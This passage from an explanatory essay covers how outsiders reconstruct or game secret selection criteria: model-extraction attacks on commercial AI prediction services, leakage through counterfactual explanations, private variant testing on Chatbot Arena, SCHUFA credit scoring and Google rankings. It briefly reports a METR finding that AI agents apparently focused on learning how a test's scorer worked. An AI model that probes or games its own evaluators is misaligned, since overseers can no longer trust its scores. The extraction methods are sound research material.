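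The assumption about the sum matters because yes and no answers reveal only how the weights compare with one another. A selector that doubled all its weights and its threshold would make the same decisions. Lowd and Meek therefore set one weight to 1 or −1 and measure the others against it. They also begin differently, with one message that gets through and one that doesn't. They change one message's features to match the other's, a feature at a time, until the decision flips. This identifies a feature that affects the decision and a starting point near the threshold.

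Lowd and Meek's spammer ultimately wants the lowest-cost change that gets a message through. If the selector is linear and each feature has a fixed cost per unit, the spammer can achieve this by changing only the feature with the most weight per unit of cost. The original bus plan was 0.20 short. Suppose a point on savings would cost the office $3 million and a point on emissions cuts would cost $1 million. Savings carries twice the weight, but a million dollars adds 0.15 to the total when spent on emissions cuts and only 0.10 when spent on savings. The office should therefore spend $1.33 million on emissions cuts rather than $2 million on savings.

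### Features that are either present or absent

A line search works only on features that vary by degrees, not on yes-or-no features such as whether an email contains a given word or a policy has an expiry date. Lowd and Meek proved that working out whether a yes-or-no feature can ever affect a linear selector's decision is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. A feature with a small weight changes the decision only if some combination of the other features brings the total to just short of the threshold. With many features, there may be too many combinations to check.

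Getting a message past the filter is much easier than understanding the filter. Lowd and Meek's method for such features starts with a legitimate message that passes and makes it more like the spam, removing one difference at a time or replacing two differences with one, as long as the message still passes. They proved that, if every change counts equally, the final message differs from the spam by at most twice the minimum number of changes needed to pass.

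They tested this on two simulated filters, trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages that the recipients had labeled as spam or legitimate. In more than half of the successful runs, the disguised message needed at most 17% more changes than the minimum, and the worst needed 50% more. The median number of test messages ranged from about 9,000 to 261,000, depending on the filter and how many words the spammer could try. In 16% of runs against one filter and 28% against the other, the search could not start because no change to the words in the message body flipped the decision.

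A transport office can't submit thousands of bus plans the way a spammer can send thousands of test messages. Still, the result confirms that a proposer can win without knowing the selector's weights.

### Extraction from commercial AI services

Probing needs far fewer submissions when a selector returns more than a yes or no. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, studied online services that let customers train a prediction model and charge others to use it. The services returned each decision with a confidence value, such as a 73% probability that an applicant is a good credit risk.

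Many of these models were logistic regressions, which compute their confidence p from the weighted total of the features and a constant b:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(w·x + b)))

Anyone who sees p can reverse the calculation:

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = w·x + b

Each answer now gives a linear equation whose only unknowns are the weights and b. With d features there are d + 1 unknowns, so d + 1 queries are enough, provided that none of them repeats information from the others. Reconstructing a selector with five criteria that returned such values would take six submissions, compared with 30 for the line search.

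Tramèr and colleagues tried this on Amazon's service, using models they had trained in their own accounts as stand-ins for somebody else's. They needed 650 queries, costing 7 cents, to copy a model that recognises handwritten digits, and 1,485 queries, costing 15 cents, to copy one that predicts income. On a rival service, BigML, they copied decision trees, which sort cases through a series of questions. The confidence value identified the branch where a case ended up, so the researchers could change one feature at a time and see when the value changed. This took 1,150 queries for a credit-rating tree and 4,013 for a tree built from a survey about steak. All four copies had 100% fidelity on the cases tested.

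The researchers needed many more queries when they used only the decisions. For their two-class logistic regressions, equation-solving had taken 41 queries on average, whereas Lowd and Meek's line search took about 2,050. *Adaptive retraining* fits a model to the answers so far, submits the cases with the least certain predictions, and fits the model again. It reached a fidelity of over 99% with 827 queries on average. Models with several possible outcomes took about 26,000 queries, roughly 100 times as many as equation-solving. Small neural networks took about 108,000, and even then the copies disagreed with the originals on 1 to 2% of cases.

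Adaptive retraining comes from *active learning*, a branch of machine learning concerned with training models on few labeled examples, because labeling costs money. Chandrasekaran and colleagues point out that copying a model is essentially the same problem, with the model being copied supplying the labels. Any active-learning method that can invent its own examples is therefore also an extraction method, and advances in one field carry over to the other.

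They demonstrated this with an existing algorithm that tracks all the weights consistent with the answers so far, much like the polyhedron in Otto and colleagues' work, and constructs queries that shrink this set quickly. It recovered a linear rule with 64 features almost exactly from 900 yes-or-no answers. They also tested a second algorithm on a selector that gave the wrong answer at random 40% of the time. It needed 36,546 queries, about 40 times as many, to reach the same accuracy. Random mistakes therefore make a selector's rule harder to recover, but they average out if the proposer can submit enough queries.

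### Which models are hard to copy

Linear selectors are the easiest to copy, and decision trees with informative outputs are not much harder. Tramèr and colleagues suspected that ensembles, which combine the answers of many models, would be harder to copy, but they didn't test any. A common ensemble is the random forest, a collection of decision trees that vote. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (2025) notes that a random forest is equivalent to a single decision tree, so it is reasonable to aim for a copy that agrees with it on every possible input. But the equivalent tree may be very large, and copying it may take correspondingly many queries.

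Neural networks are harder still to copy when an outsider sees only their decisions. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) explains one reason. These networks consist of layers of simple units, each active for some inputs and inactive for others. An outsider learns about a unit by finding inputs at which it switches. Some units are active almost all the time, and finding inputs at which they switch becomes exponentially harder as the network gets deeper. Ignoring even one such unit makes the copy noticeably wrong. The paper proposes recovering the missing information from deeper layers.

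Ito, Miura and Todo (2026), in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, carried out a complete extraction of small neural networks using only the networks' decisions. The copies gave the same answer as the originals on over 98% of cases. The originals had four or six hidden layers of 16 units each and sorted small pictures of digits or clothes. An AI that reads policy proposals would be vastly larger, so this result gives little reason to think that anyone could recover its internal parameters from acceptances and rejections.

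Imitating a large model's behavior is a more realistic aim than recovering its parameters. In *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) cite research that reproduced performance similar to that of GPT-3.5, an older language model, with minimal resources. But they conclude that current theory can't establish how much of a model an outsider could extract under given constraints. There is therefore no guarantee that a selector's complexity will keep its criteria secret.

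*Beyond Labeling Oracles* (2023) argues that published results exaggerate how well such attacks work. Some researchers reported copying complex language models with only a couple of thousand queries, although active-learning researchers, who face the same problem, rarely do so well. According to the paper, most of the reported success comes from data the attackers already had. Someone with a large collection of realistic cases can train a decent model with little information from the target.

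Line searches and equation-solving work on invented cases, so this criticism doesn't affect them, but it does affect what one should expect from probing a complicated selector. If a consultancy with twenty years of transport bids on file predicts the selector's decisions well after three test submissions, most of that accuracy probably comes from the files.

### From queries to policy proposals

Amazon charged a hundredth of a cent per query, but a credible transport plan takes months of staff time, and many selectors consider plans only once a year. At one probe a year, the line search would take 30 years, and the weights would probably change long before then. Lowd and Meek leave open how well their approach works against a selector that keeps changing.

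A probe that passes can cause trouble too, because the office must then build what it proposed or explain why it won't. If proposals are public, rivals can learn from the probe without submitting their own. The selector may also notice a series of plans that are identical except for one score.

An office also can't set its scores at will. It would probably struggle to raise public support for a bus plan from 5.6 to 9.6 without changing the plan's cost or its effect on growth. The office writes a document, and the selector turns it into scores, so an office aiming for 6.9 on savings may end up with 7.3. The office may not even know all the features that the selector uses, whereas Lowd and Meek assume that the prober does.

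Tramèr and colleagues tested a mild version of this problem, in which the service converted a customer's inputs into its own features before deciding. The line search no longer worked because the prober could not change one feature at a time, but adaptive retraining was about as accurate as before on the linear models they tried. An office could do something similar by gathering the plans it might realistically submit and sending the one whose outcome it finds hardest to predict. It would learn more slowly than with invented plans, but every probe would be a genuine proposal.

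Genuine proposals also attract less suspicion than invented ones. Chandrasekaran and colleagues remark that invented cases can be awkward when a person has to judge them. A panel of officials would surely wonder about a plan that is mediocre in every respect except its extraordinary popularity. An AI selector might simply rate it, unless its builders had told it to look for such plans.

AI may also make probes easier to produce, since a system that can draft one plausible plan can draft fifty variants of it. Some systems may start probing without being asked. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that AI agents in a test had appeared to be driven mainly by learning how the test's scorer worked.

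### Filing many variants at once

The 30-year estimate assumes that the office submits one plan at a time. If it instead submitted one variant for each of the five criteria in parallel, it could finish in six rounds. Submitting more variants per round would shorten the search further. For example, three evenly spaced versions of the savings score divide the remaining interval into four parts, and the answers show which part contains the crossing. The ordinary search would need two rounds to narrow the interval that much.

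| Rounds | Variants per criterion in each round | Submissions per round | Total submissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 5 | 30 |
| 3 | 3 | 15 | 45 |
| 2 | 7 | 35 | 70 |
| 1 | 63 | 315 | 315 |

All four schedules locate the crossings equally precisely. The three-round schedule needs only 50% more submissions than the six-round schedule, but the single-round schedule needs more than ten times as many as the six-round one, because a proposer who files everything at once can't use early answers to avoid wasting later probes.

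Fifteen offices could split these plans between them, each submitting one a year, and finish the three-round schedule in three years if they coordinated their plans and shared the results. A common base plan would help them learn more from each submission, but they could do without one because the inequalities from accepted and rejected proposals can combine plans of any kind.

Offices that compete for the same money have a reason not to share their results with each other. But a consultancy that writes bids for many clients sees all of their results, and a national association of transport offices might too. A selector that assumes each proposer has only one submission a year may therefore underestimate how quickly outsiders can learn.

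Parallel probing works less well if the selector picks a single winner. If one of fifteen variants wins, the proposers learn only that the other fourteen scored no higher. A strong bid from a rival could also beat all fifteen, and the proposers would then learn almost nothing about how their variants compare.

### Private testing on an AI leaderboard

AI companies have tested many variants on Chatbot Arena, a public website where users put a question to two anonymous AI models and vote for the better answer. The voters are in effect a selector with unwritten criteria, which are whatever makes people prefer one answer to another, and the companies are the proposers. The site ranks models with a formula equivalent to the conditional logit for menus of two.

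Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Chatbot Arena let some companies test several models privately and publish only the score of the one they chose. They counted 27 private models from Meta and 10 from Google between January and March 2025. Meta's 27 were all tested in the month before it released Llama 4, and its total was 43 including those on a separate leaderboard for models that handle images. They found no private models from academic labs and suspect that only some participants knew private testing was available.

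Private testing can raise a company's score even if the company learns nothing about the voters. Every score depends partly on luck, so the best of several tends to be too high. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1052 and 1069. The gap was well within the margins of error, but four other models ranked between the two copies. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. Simulations suggest that the advantage grows with the number of variants. The paper is inconsistent about the size of the effect, reporting about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another.

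This kind of luck matters less to a transport office with a fixed scoring sheet than to a company facing a changing crowd of voters. But if a selector's ratings of the same plan vary between readings, submitting ten equally good versions will improve the chance that one passes.

The companies could also learn what voters want. Each model on the site receives real questions from users, so a company with more models collects more questions. When Singh and colleagues went from one variant to three, their share of the questions rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. To measure the effect of such data, they trained versions of a model on different mixtures of examples. Raising the share of examples from the site from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on a test that closely tracks the site's rankings. It helped little on other tasks, so the training mostly improved the model's ability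 to satisfy this selector, which is close to the definition of gaming.

Most of the paper's authors worked for Cohere, a company that competes on the same leaderboard, which they disclose. They had no access to the scores of other companies' private models. Their evidence shows that Meta tested 27 variants, but it can't show how Meta chose among them or whether it used the results to work out what voters reward.

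## What scores and stated reasons give away

The line search took 30 probes because each answer was only a yes or no. Numeric scores reduce the work to about one submission per criterion. Stated reasons can reduce it further, and in the extreme case a single rejection letter is enough to work out every weight.

A *feature-importance* explanation lists the criteria that mattered most to a decision, and a *gradient* gives the rate at which the score would change with each criterion. A *counterfactual* explanation describes a change that would have reversed the decision, which makes it the most practical kind of reason for anyone who wants to try again. It also locates a point exactly on the boundary between acceptance and rejection, which the line search could only approach. If the stated change is the smallest that would have reversed the decision, every plan that differs from the rejected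 one by less must also fail.

### One letter, five weights

Suppose the transport office submits the plan that scores 5.6 on everything, which falls 0.4 short of the threshold. The selector rejects it and lists the smallest set of changes that would have got it accepted. When several scores can change at once, the most familiar measure of "smallest" is Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The second column shows the figures the office would receive under that definition.

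| Criterion | Stated rise | Rise ÷ sum of rises | Secret weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savings | 0.53 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Growth | 0.44 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Equality | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Emissions cuts | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Public support | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| **Total** | **1.78** | **1.00** | **1.00** |

The stated rises are in the same ratio as the weights, so the office can find the weights by dividing each rise by the sum of the rises. It can then find the threshold by adding the rises to its plan and calculating the new total, which is 6.00.

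To see why this works, let w be the list of weights and d the list of changes. The changes add w·d to the plan's total, and this has to equal the shortfall g. If |w| and |d| are the lengths of the two lists, treated as arrows in space, and θ is the angle between them, then

w·d = |w| × |d| × cos θ = g

The office can't alter |w| or g, so d is shortest when cos θ is largest. Its largest value is 1, which it reaches when the two arrows point the same way. The smallest change is therefore a multiple of the weights:

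d = (g ÷ |w|²) × w

In the example, |w|² is 0.225, so each criterion rises by 0.4 ÷ 0.225, or about 1.78, times its weight. Raising savings alone by 1.33 would also get the plan accepted, but the Euclidean distance would be 1.33 instead of 0.84. Because the distance squares each change, one large change adds more to it than several small ones with the same total. The smallest change therefore raises all the criteria, and raises those with the greatest weight most.

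Otto and colleagues prove more generally that one counterfactual explanation is enough to recover any linear selector, however many criteria it has, as long as the distance measure is *differentiable* (roughly, has no sharp corners). The weights are then proportional to the gradient of the distance measure at the stated change. For Euclidean distance, this gradient points in the same direction as the change. If the selector had summed cubes instead of squares, the weights would be in the ratio of the squares of the stated rises, so the office has to know which measure the selector uses.

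### Distance measures that give away less

Some common measures do have corners. One adds up the sizes of the changes. The smallest change that makes up 0.4 is then a change to only the criterion with the largest weight, so the selector would tell the office to raise savings by 1.33. The office could infer that no criterion outweighs savings, but not how the other four compare. Another measure counts only the largest single change. The selector would then ask for 0.4 more on every criterion, as it would with any other positive weights that sum to 1.

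Each explanation supplies one point on the threshold, which gives a linear equation in the weights. With p criteria, p independent points determine the weights and the threshold, apart from their overall scale. Otto and colleagues give a procedure that uses p + 1 explanations. The first shows in which direction the selector's explanations move a plan, and the other p start from plans chosen so that their equations are independent.

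The office should choose starting plans that differ on criteria other than savings, because two that differed only on savings would lead to the same point on the threshold. If it resubmits the 5.6 plan with one more point on growth, the required rise in savings drops from 1.33 to 0.50. A point on growth therefore replaces 0.83 points on savings, so growth must have 0.83 times the weight of savings. Three more letters, one each for equality, emissions cuts and public support, would give the remaining weights. The office therefore needs five explanations in total, one fewer than the general bound of six for five criteria.

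These results assume a linear selector, scores that can take any value, and a stated change that is exactly the smallest possible. Real selection is likely to break all three assumptions to some extent. Scores stop at 10, a policy either has an expiry date or doesn't, and a town can't change its region. Otto and colleagues don't cover fixed or yes-or-no features. Their theorems also don't apply when software finds a fairly small change instead of the smallest one, which they note happens often.

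A selector might add a safety margin so that the revised plan would still pass if its scores fell slightly, but this does little to hide the criteria. If the office knows the size of the margin and the distance measure is differentiable, it can reconstruct the criteria from one explanation and one ordinary decision. For other distance measures, it needs p + 1 of each.

### Experiments with less tidy models

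Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 25 studies of attacks that exploit explanations, 13 of which tried to copy a model. Gradients gave some of the largest reductions in the number of queries needed. For a linear model, a single gradient is the list of weights. Few selectors are exactly linear, but gradients also helped with more complex models. With a small neural network that recognises handwritten digits, Milli and colleagues reached 95% accuracy after 10 queries that returned gradients, compared with 1,000 that returned only decisions. On a harder image task, MEGEX matched an earlier attack with 2.5 million queries instead of 20 million.

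Counterfactual explanations are closer to what a rejected proposer might receive. The survey reports that Aïvodji and colleagues used 1,000 queries to copy a model trained on a standard dataset with about 93% fidelity, although they knew only each feature's individual distribution. Copying became easier when the model offered several different ways to pass, as a helpful selector might. Wang and colleagues asked for the counterfactual of a counterfactual to learn about the boundary from both sides. The method in *From Counterfactuals to Trees* recovers decision trees exactly, often with far fewer queries than the best-known method that uses no explanations.

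Feature-importance explanations helped less consistently. Yan and colleagues trained copies to imitate a model's explanations as well as its decisions, which raised accuracy by 1.25 to 9.25 percentage points on four image tasks. An earlier attack by Oksuz and colleagues used such explanations to choose the next query. It closely copied a simple model of breast cancer data with 100 queries, but explanations of individual pixels were too uninformative to help with images.

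Oksuz and colleagues warn against ranking these attacks. Many of the studies changed their query strategy or the design of the copy at the same time as they added explanations, so the explanations may not account for all of the gains. None of the 13 studies copied a model that reads text, so they offer no direct evidence about an AI that reads policy proposals and replies in prose. Withholding explanations doesn't fully solve the problem, because an attacker can derive rough ones from the decisions alone. In one study, these preserved part of the advantage.

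### OpenSCHUFA

SCHUFA, a private German company, rates how reliably people will pay their bills, using a secret method. It holds data on more than 68 million people, and a poor score can keep someone from getting a loan or a phone contract. In early 2018, two civil society groups, Open Knowledge Foundation Germany and AlgorithmWatch, launched OpenSCHUFA to find out how the company calculated its scores. They encouraged people to request the data SCHUFA held on them and donate a copy.

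By the project's own account in a post by the Open Knowledge Foundation (2018), people sent SCHUFA more than 30,000 requests in ten months but donated only about 3,000 records. Data journalists at Bayerischer Rundfunk and Spiegel Online analysed the records and found that many people had bad scores even though their files contained nothing negative. SCHUFA had at most three pieces of information on almost a quarter of the donors, yet it issued scores to two decimal places. Age, sex and frequent moves seemed to matter, and young men often had worse scores. SCHUFA also kept several versions of its scores in use, so a person's rating could depend on which version a bank requested.

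The records suggest that the score depended on much more than negative entries, since some people without debts or defaults got bad scores. The Open Knowledge Foundation concluded that the procedure must be broken, but that doesn't follow, because a short credit history might predict missed payments even for someone who has never missed one.

OpenSCHUFA could not determine how much each factor counted, or whether SCHUFA used the factors separately or in combination, even though the donors' records contained exact scores. A large share of the files were nearly empty, the scores came from several formulas, and the donors were volunteers, who may not have resembled the population as a whole. If there had been one formula, a weighted sum of 250 attributes (roughly the number SCHUFA used at the time), and every attribute had been visible, 251 suitably varied records would have been enough to solve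 for it, and the project had about twelve times that many records.

The team had planned to correct such distortions by asking particular groups for more data. Then, in May 2018, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people a right of access to their data, began to apply, and SCHUFA started sending people much less information. Records donated after that were useless to the project.

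### Two rulings on explaining a score

The same regulation later worked against secrecy. Under the GDPR, people subject to certain automated decisions can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". It was unclear whether this right applied to SCHUFA, which only produces scores, while banks decide whom to lend to. A consumer whose credit application had failed because of his SCHUFA score asked for the logic behind it, and the question reached the EU's highest court, according to the case summary *CJEU, judgment of 7 December 2023, C-634/21, SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)*. The Court of Justice of the European Union announced in its press release *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023) that scoring is itself an automated decision if clients such as banks give the score a determining role, so in such cases the rules cover a selector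 that only rates people, even though someone else makes the final decision.

The second ruling, the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), dealt with what such an explanation must contain. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her not creditworthy in an automated assessment. When she asked why, the agency sent her a score that showed very good credit standing. It added that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting", and refused to say more because its method was a trade secret.

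An Austrian court appointed an expert to decide what information the agency had to give CK. He asked for the data it had used, the mathematical formula, the value it had assigned to her on each factor, and the ranges of data that would receive the same value. So that CK could check this information, he also asked for a list of scores that the agency had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. All of this would be very useful to a proposer trying to reconstruct a selector's criteria.

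The EU court did not go that far. It held that people have a right to an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles the agency actually applied. A complex formula would not meet this requirement, and the agency doesn't necessarily have to disclose its full algorithm. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different data about her would have changed the result. An agency that claims trade secrecy must show the disputed information to a court or regulator, which decides how much the person may see. National law can't automatically deny access whenever trade secrets are at stake.

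Langenbucher and Bauer (2025) read this as an endorsement of counterfactual explanations. In *Explaining credit scores*, they argue that such explanations need not reveal a company's "secret sauce", because each one concerns a single case, from which outsiders typically can't reconstruct the whole logic. This is plausible for a complicated model, but Otto and colleagues' theorem shows that one explanation is enough to reconstruct a linear selector if it states the exact smallest change. The court's suggested alternative to disclosing a formula could then reveal the formula, at least to a recipient who knows some algebra.

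Langenbucher and Bauer also worry that a company could choose examples that make its decisions look good, since nobody else can check them against the model. A proposer should be careful too, because stated reasons speed up reconstruction only if they are true. If CK had tried to reconstruct the agency's criteria from its claim of equal weighting and the flattering score it sent her, her model would have failed to predict the decision she was complaining about.

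### The score SCHUFA published

On 17 March 2026, SCHUFA introduced a new score with published criteria. Huertas (2026) reports in *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms* that the score uses 12 criteria in place of roughly 250 attributes. SCHUFA described its greater transparency as voluntary, but Huertas notes that commentators thought the court's rulings had left it little choice. On its website, SCHUFA explains that each criterion earns points, which people can add up themselves to get a total from 100 to 999. It calls this the world's first completely transparent credit score.

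The published points include details that OpenSCHUFA would have struggled to recover. According to Huertas, somebody with no record of payment problems gets 264 points for that criterion, little more than a quarter of the maximum score. Somebody who has resolved a payment problem gets 100 points at first, 135 after a year and 152 after two years. If a problem remains unresolved, SCHUFA doesn't calculate a score. Several credit enquiries within 28 days count as one, so people who compare loan offers no longer lose points for each enquiry. The old formula was different, but the published one shows how somebody with a clean payment record can get a low score without any error in the calculation.

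By March 2026, only about a quarter of the companies that used SCHUFA's older industry scores had switched to the new one, and the older scores will remain available until the end of 2028. People can therefore recalculate their new score exactly and still lose a contract because of an old score they can't see.

In June 2026, Germany's federation of consumer organisations (vzbv) examined complaints that local advice centers had recorded between March and May. *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026) includes cases of people whose ratings fell when the new system arrived, although their finances hadn't changed. SCHUFA expected 8% of consumers to drop to a lower class, which would be more than five million people if that share applied to everyone on file. Some who asked why their ratings had changed received only general information about the procedure. One complained that he couldn't see which factors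 had caused the change or how to improve his score. The federation warns that its cases can't show how common such problems are.

Other complaints were about the criteria themselves. A man with more than €300,000 in liquid assets and no debts objected to his score of 695. Another person asked what their flat had to do with their finances, and several people resented losing points for switching to a cheaper bank or electricity provider. These objections are about the reasons behind the weights, which a table of points doesn't show. Some people also said they felt forced to plan their contracts around the score. According to vzbv, a new provision of German data protection law will set more detailed rules for scoring from November 2026.

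### What a selector owes to those it rejects

The two EU rulings protect people whose personal data a company has processed, so they give the transport office no right to an explanation of why its bus plan failed. But people generally expect a public body to give reasons when it turns them down, and the court's main argument, that people can't effectively contest a decision without understanding what led to it, also applies here. If a ministry rejected the bus plan without giving reasons, the office couldn't tell whether the ministry had misread the savings estimate, applied an unlawful criterion or simply preferred another town's trams.

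A reason is useful if it helps the recipient challenge the decision or submit something better next time. Both uses require accurate information about how the selector decides, which is also what a proposer needs to game the selector. This makes it hard for a public selector to give useful reasons while keeping its criteria secret.

The selector can compromise by giving coarse reasons, but these can lead the recipient to change too little or too much. The office's plan scored 5.6 on every criterion. If the selector rounds the five stated rises to the nearest whole point, four of them become zero and the office is told only "one more point on savings". A plan revised in this way would total 5.90 and be rejected again, which in an annual competition would set the office back a year. If the selector instead rounded every rise up, the office would add a full point on all five criteria and reach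 6.60, although raising savings alone by one and a third points would have been enough.

Vaguer reasons leave the recipient with even more to work out. An office told that "savings were too low" knows what to improve but not by how much, so it may spend money on more savings than it needs. This is hardest on occasional applicants, who can't work out the missing detail by comparing dozens of letters, as a consultancy might.

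### Recommending an action instead

A selector can also tell the office what to do without explaining why. *Bayesian Persuasion for Algorithmic Recourse* (Harris, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2021) studies this approach for a linear selector that keeps its rule secret. Applicants begin with some idea of what the rule might be. The selector announces in advance how it will turn the rule into recommendations, then recommends one action. The applicant follows the advice only if it is in their interest, given what they now believe.

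For example, suppose the office can make either a thorough revision, which is certain to get the plan accepted, or a quick one, which it thinks has an 80% chance of being enough. The selector knows whether the quick revision would be enough, but prefers thorough ones. As in the gaming model at the start, acceptance is worth +1 to the office and rejection −1. Making the thorough revision lowers the office's payoff by 0.8, and making the quick one lowers it by 0.2.

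If the selector does not disclose its rule, the thorough revision is worth 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 to the office and the quick one is worth 0.8 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.4 on average, so the office always chooses the quick one. If the selector discloses the rule, the office makes the thorough revision only in the 20% of cases that require it.

The selector can get the office to make thorough revisions more often by recommending one whenever the plan needs it, and also in 7 out of 12 cases where a quick one would be enough. Given this recommendation, the chance that a quick revision would be enough falls from 80% to 70%. The quick revision is then worth 0.7 − 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.2, the same as the thorough one, so the office has no reason to ignore the advice.

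| What the selector does | Share of thorough revisions | Average value to the office |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the rule secret and gives no advice | 0% | 0.40 |
| Discloses the rule | 20% | 0.68 |
| Recommends an action | 67% | 0.40 |

The selector does much better by giving recommendations than by either alternative. Harris and colleagues prove that the best recommendations never leave the selector worse off on average, and in simulations with home equity loan data they found a clear advantage across a wide range of conditions. The office in the example does no worse than under complete secrecy, but it loses everything it would have gained from disclosure. When the selector recommends a thorough revision, the extra work is unnecessary 70% of the time, and the office can't tell when.

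A lender may be comfortable with that, but a ministry would find it harder to defend a policy of regularly telling towns to do more than its own rules require. The method also works only if the selector announces that policy in advance and sticks to it, and if both sides start with the same beliefs about the rule. A bare recommendation probably would not satisfy the EU court in a case about personal data, because it doesn't describe the procedure and principles that the selector applied.

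Langenbucher and Bauer would have a neutral intermediary, such as a regulator, inspect the model and produce standardized explanations on request, instead of the selector. This would prevent a selector from choosing flattering examples or sending somebody like CK a score that contradicts the decision. Proposers could then rely on the explanations more safely when reconstructing the criteria, but the intermediary would still have to decide how precise to make them.

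## Learning from search rankings and from stand-in AI models

An outsider can still learn a lot from a selector that gives no reasons if it ranks proposals instead of just accepting or rejecting them. A ranking of ten proposals shows which one did better in each of the 45 possible pairs.

| What the selector publishes about ten proposals | Pairs with a known order | Possible outcomes |
|---|---|---|
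| The winner | 9 | 10 |
| Which five passed | 25 | 252 |
| The full ranking | 45 | 3,628,800 |

The 45 comparisons are partly redundant, because a selector that scores A above B and B above C must also score A above C. The nine comparisons between neighbors in the ranking therefore imply the other 36, and they include everything we would learn from knowing only the winner.

The five-plan record from the worked example shows the difference. The selector accepted both the road plan and the bus plan with better savings, but its decisions don't show which of the two it preferred, so they also fit a selector that cares only about savings. A ranking would put the bus plan first, with 6.10 against 6.00, even though the road plan scores 2 points higher on savings. The bus plan is ahead only on equality and emissions cuts, by 2 points each, so

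w₃ + w₄ > w₁

This rules out the savings-only selector and shows that savings has less than half of the combined weight on the first four criteria. The decisions alone set no upper limit on that share.

Anyone can type a new query into a search engine and get a new ranking of web pages for free. Other people wrote those pages, so an outsider can open them and measure their features without submitting a page of their own.

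### Fitting weights to Google's results

Su, Hu and colleagues tried to reconstruct Google's criteria this way in *How to Improve Your Google Ranking* (2010). Google has changed a great deal since then, but the method would suit any selector that publishes rankings.

In May 2009 the researchers collected Google's top 100 pages for each of 60 search terms, which were Linux commands, chemical elements, and words from music and astronomy. They recorded 17 features of every page. One was PageRank, Google's score for the number and importance of the links to a page. Most of the others counted how often the search term appeared in a particular place, such as the title, the headings or the web address. Google said it used more than 200 parameters, so the list was far from complete.

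Their main model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. If Google ranks page i above page j, the model should give page i at least as high a total. Usually no set of weights manages this for every pair, so a program looks for the weights with the lowest total penalty:

penalty = Σ cᵢ × |i − j| × D(i, j)

Here i and j are positions in Google's list, D(i, j) is 1 if the model reverses the two pages and 0 if it doesn't, and cᵢ reflects how much the page in position i matters, with pages near the top counting for more. Putting Google's first result below its eleventh therefore costs ten times as much as putting it below its second. A list of 100 pages contains 4,950 pairs, so the 15 terms that the researchers used for fitting supplied 74,250. (The conditional logit could also handle such data, by treating a ranking as a choice of the best page, then of the best remaining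 page, and so on.)

A single set of weights found at least eight of Google's top ten pages for only 18% of the terms. Su and colleagues then fitted the model in stages, with one set of weights to pick the best 50 of the 100 pages, a second to pick 25 of those, and a third to pick the final ten. On the 45 terms held out for testing, this version found at least seven of Google's top ten for 78% of terms and at least eight for 54%. Ten pages chosen at random from the 100 would include one of the top ten on average. The result is impressive for 17 features, but it doesn't measure the order within the top ten, and Google had already picked the 100 candidates from the entire web.

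PageRank had the most weight, followed by whether the search term appeared in the site's name, the page title, the page's description of itself, and the rest of the address. These features counted for less in the last stage, perhaps because most of the remaining pages already did well on them. A proposer who learned the weights from mostly weak competitors could therefore misjudge a contest between strong ones.

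The researchers also used the model to test rumors by adding a feature and checking whether predictions improved. Adding a feature for errors in a page's code made almost no difference. Adding a penalty for blogs did improve the predictions, and one article that Google ranked 62nd would have come 22nd without it. Su and colleagues concluded that Google was biased against blogs. They counted a page as a blog if the word "blog" appeared in its address, its title or Google's summary of it. Such pages ranked lower than the other 17 features predicted, but Google could have been measuring something else that blogs tended to lack.

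Su, Hu and colleagues first tried probing Google with pages of their own, before turning to its rankings of other people's pages, which they could collect as often as they liked. *How to Improve Your Search Engine Ranking* (2014), a longer version of the study, describes two failed attempts at probing. They first copied pages from two well-known websites to a new address, but Google indexed very few of them, possibly because it took the copies for spam. They then built artificial pages with the search terms in different places. Google's crawler, the program that collects pages, visited about once a week and indexed fewer than 20 pages per site, so several weeks of work produced too little data to analyze.

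### What the antitrust trial and the leak revealed

People in the search engine optimization industry make their living by guessing Google's criteria. Hobo, a blog by a practitioner with 25 years of experience, describes their usual sources as official guidance, patents, experiments, anecdotes and intuition. Su and colleagues reprinted three lists of the ten most important ranking factors, from a 2007 survey of 37 experts, a poll of internet users and a single marketing expert. Seven of the ten factors on the surveyed experts' list were about links, compared with three and one on the other two lists. None of the lists mentioned what users do with the search results.

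Court records later made it possible to check these guesses. In an antitrust case over Google's search monopoly, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) found that the company uses user data at every step, from deciding which pages to collect to ranking them. The court quotes an internal Google document that describes learning from user feedback as perhaps the main way ranking had improved over 15 years. The document predates the 2023 trial, so those years include 2009, when Su and colleagues collected their lists. One important system, Navboost, draws on 13 months of user data, according to testimony by a Google witness in the plaintiffs' proposed findings, *Google’s Contracts Harm Competition In The General Search Services Market*.

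The experts were right that links matter, but Search Engine Roundtable, a trade publication, reports from the 2025 ruling that PageRank is one component of a quality score that comes mostly from the page itself. The experts made a bigger mistake by leaving out clicks.

Su and colleagues' model predicted well even though they had no click data. One likely reason is that pages with many links also attract many clicks, so the estimated weight on PageRank may include part of the effect of clicks (omitted variable bias). If so, a website that bought links to raise its PageRank would have gained less than the model predicted, because bought links don't bring satisfied visitors.

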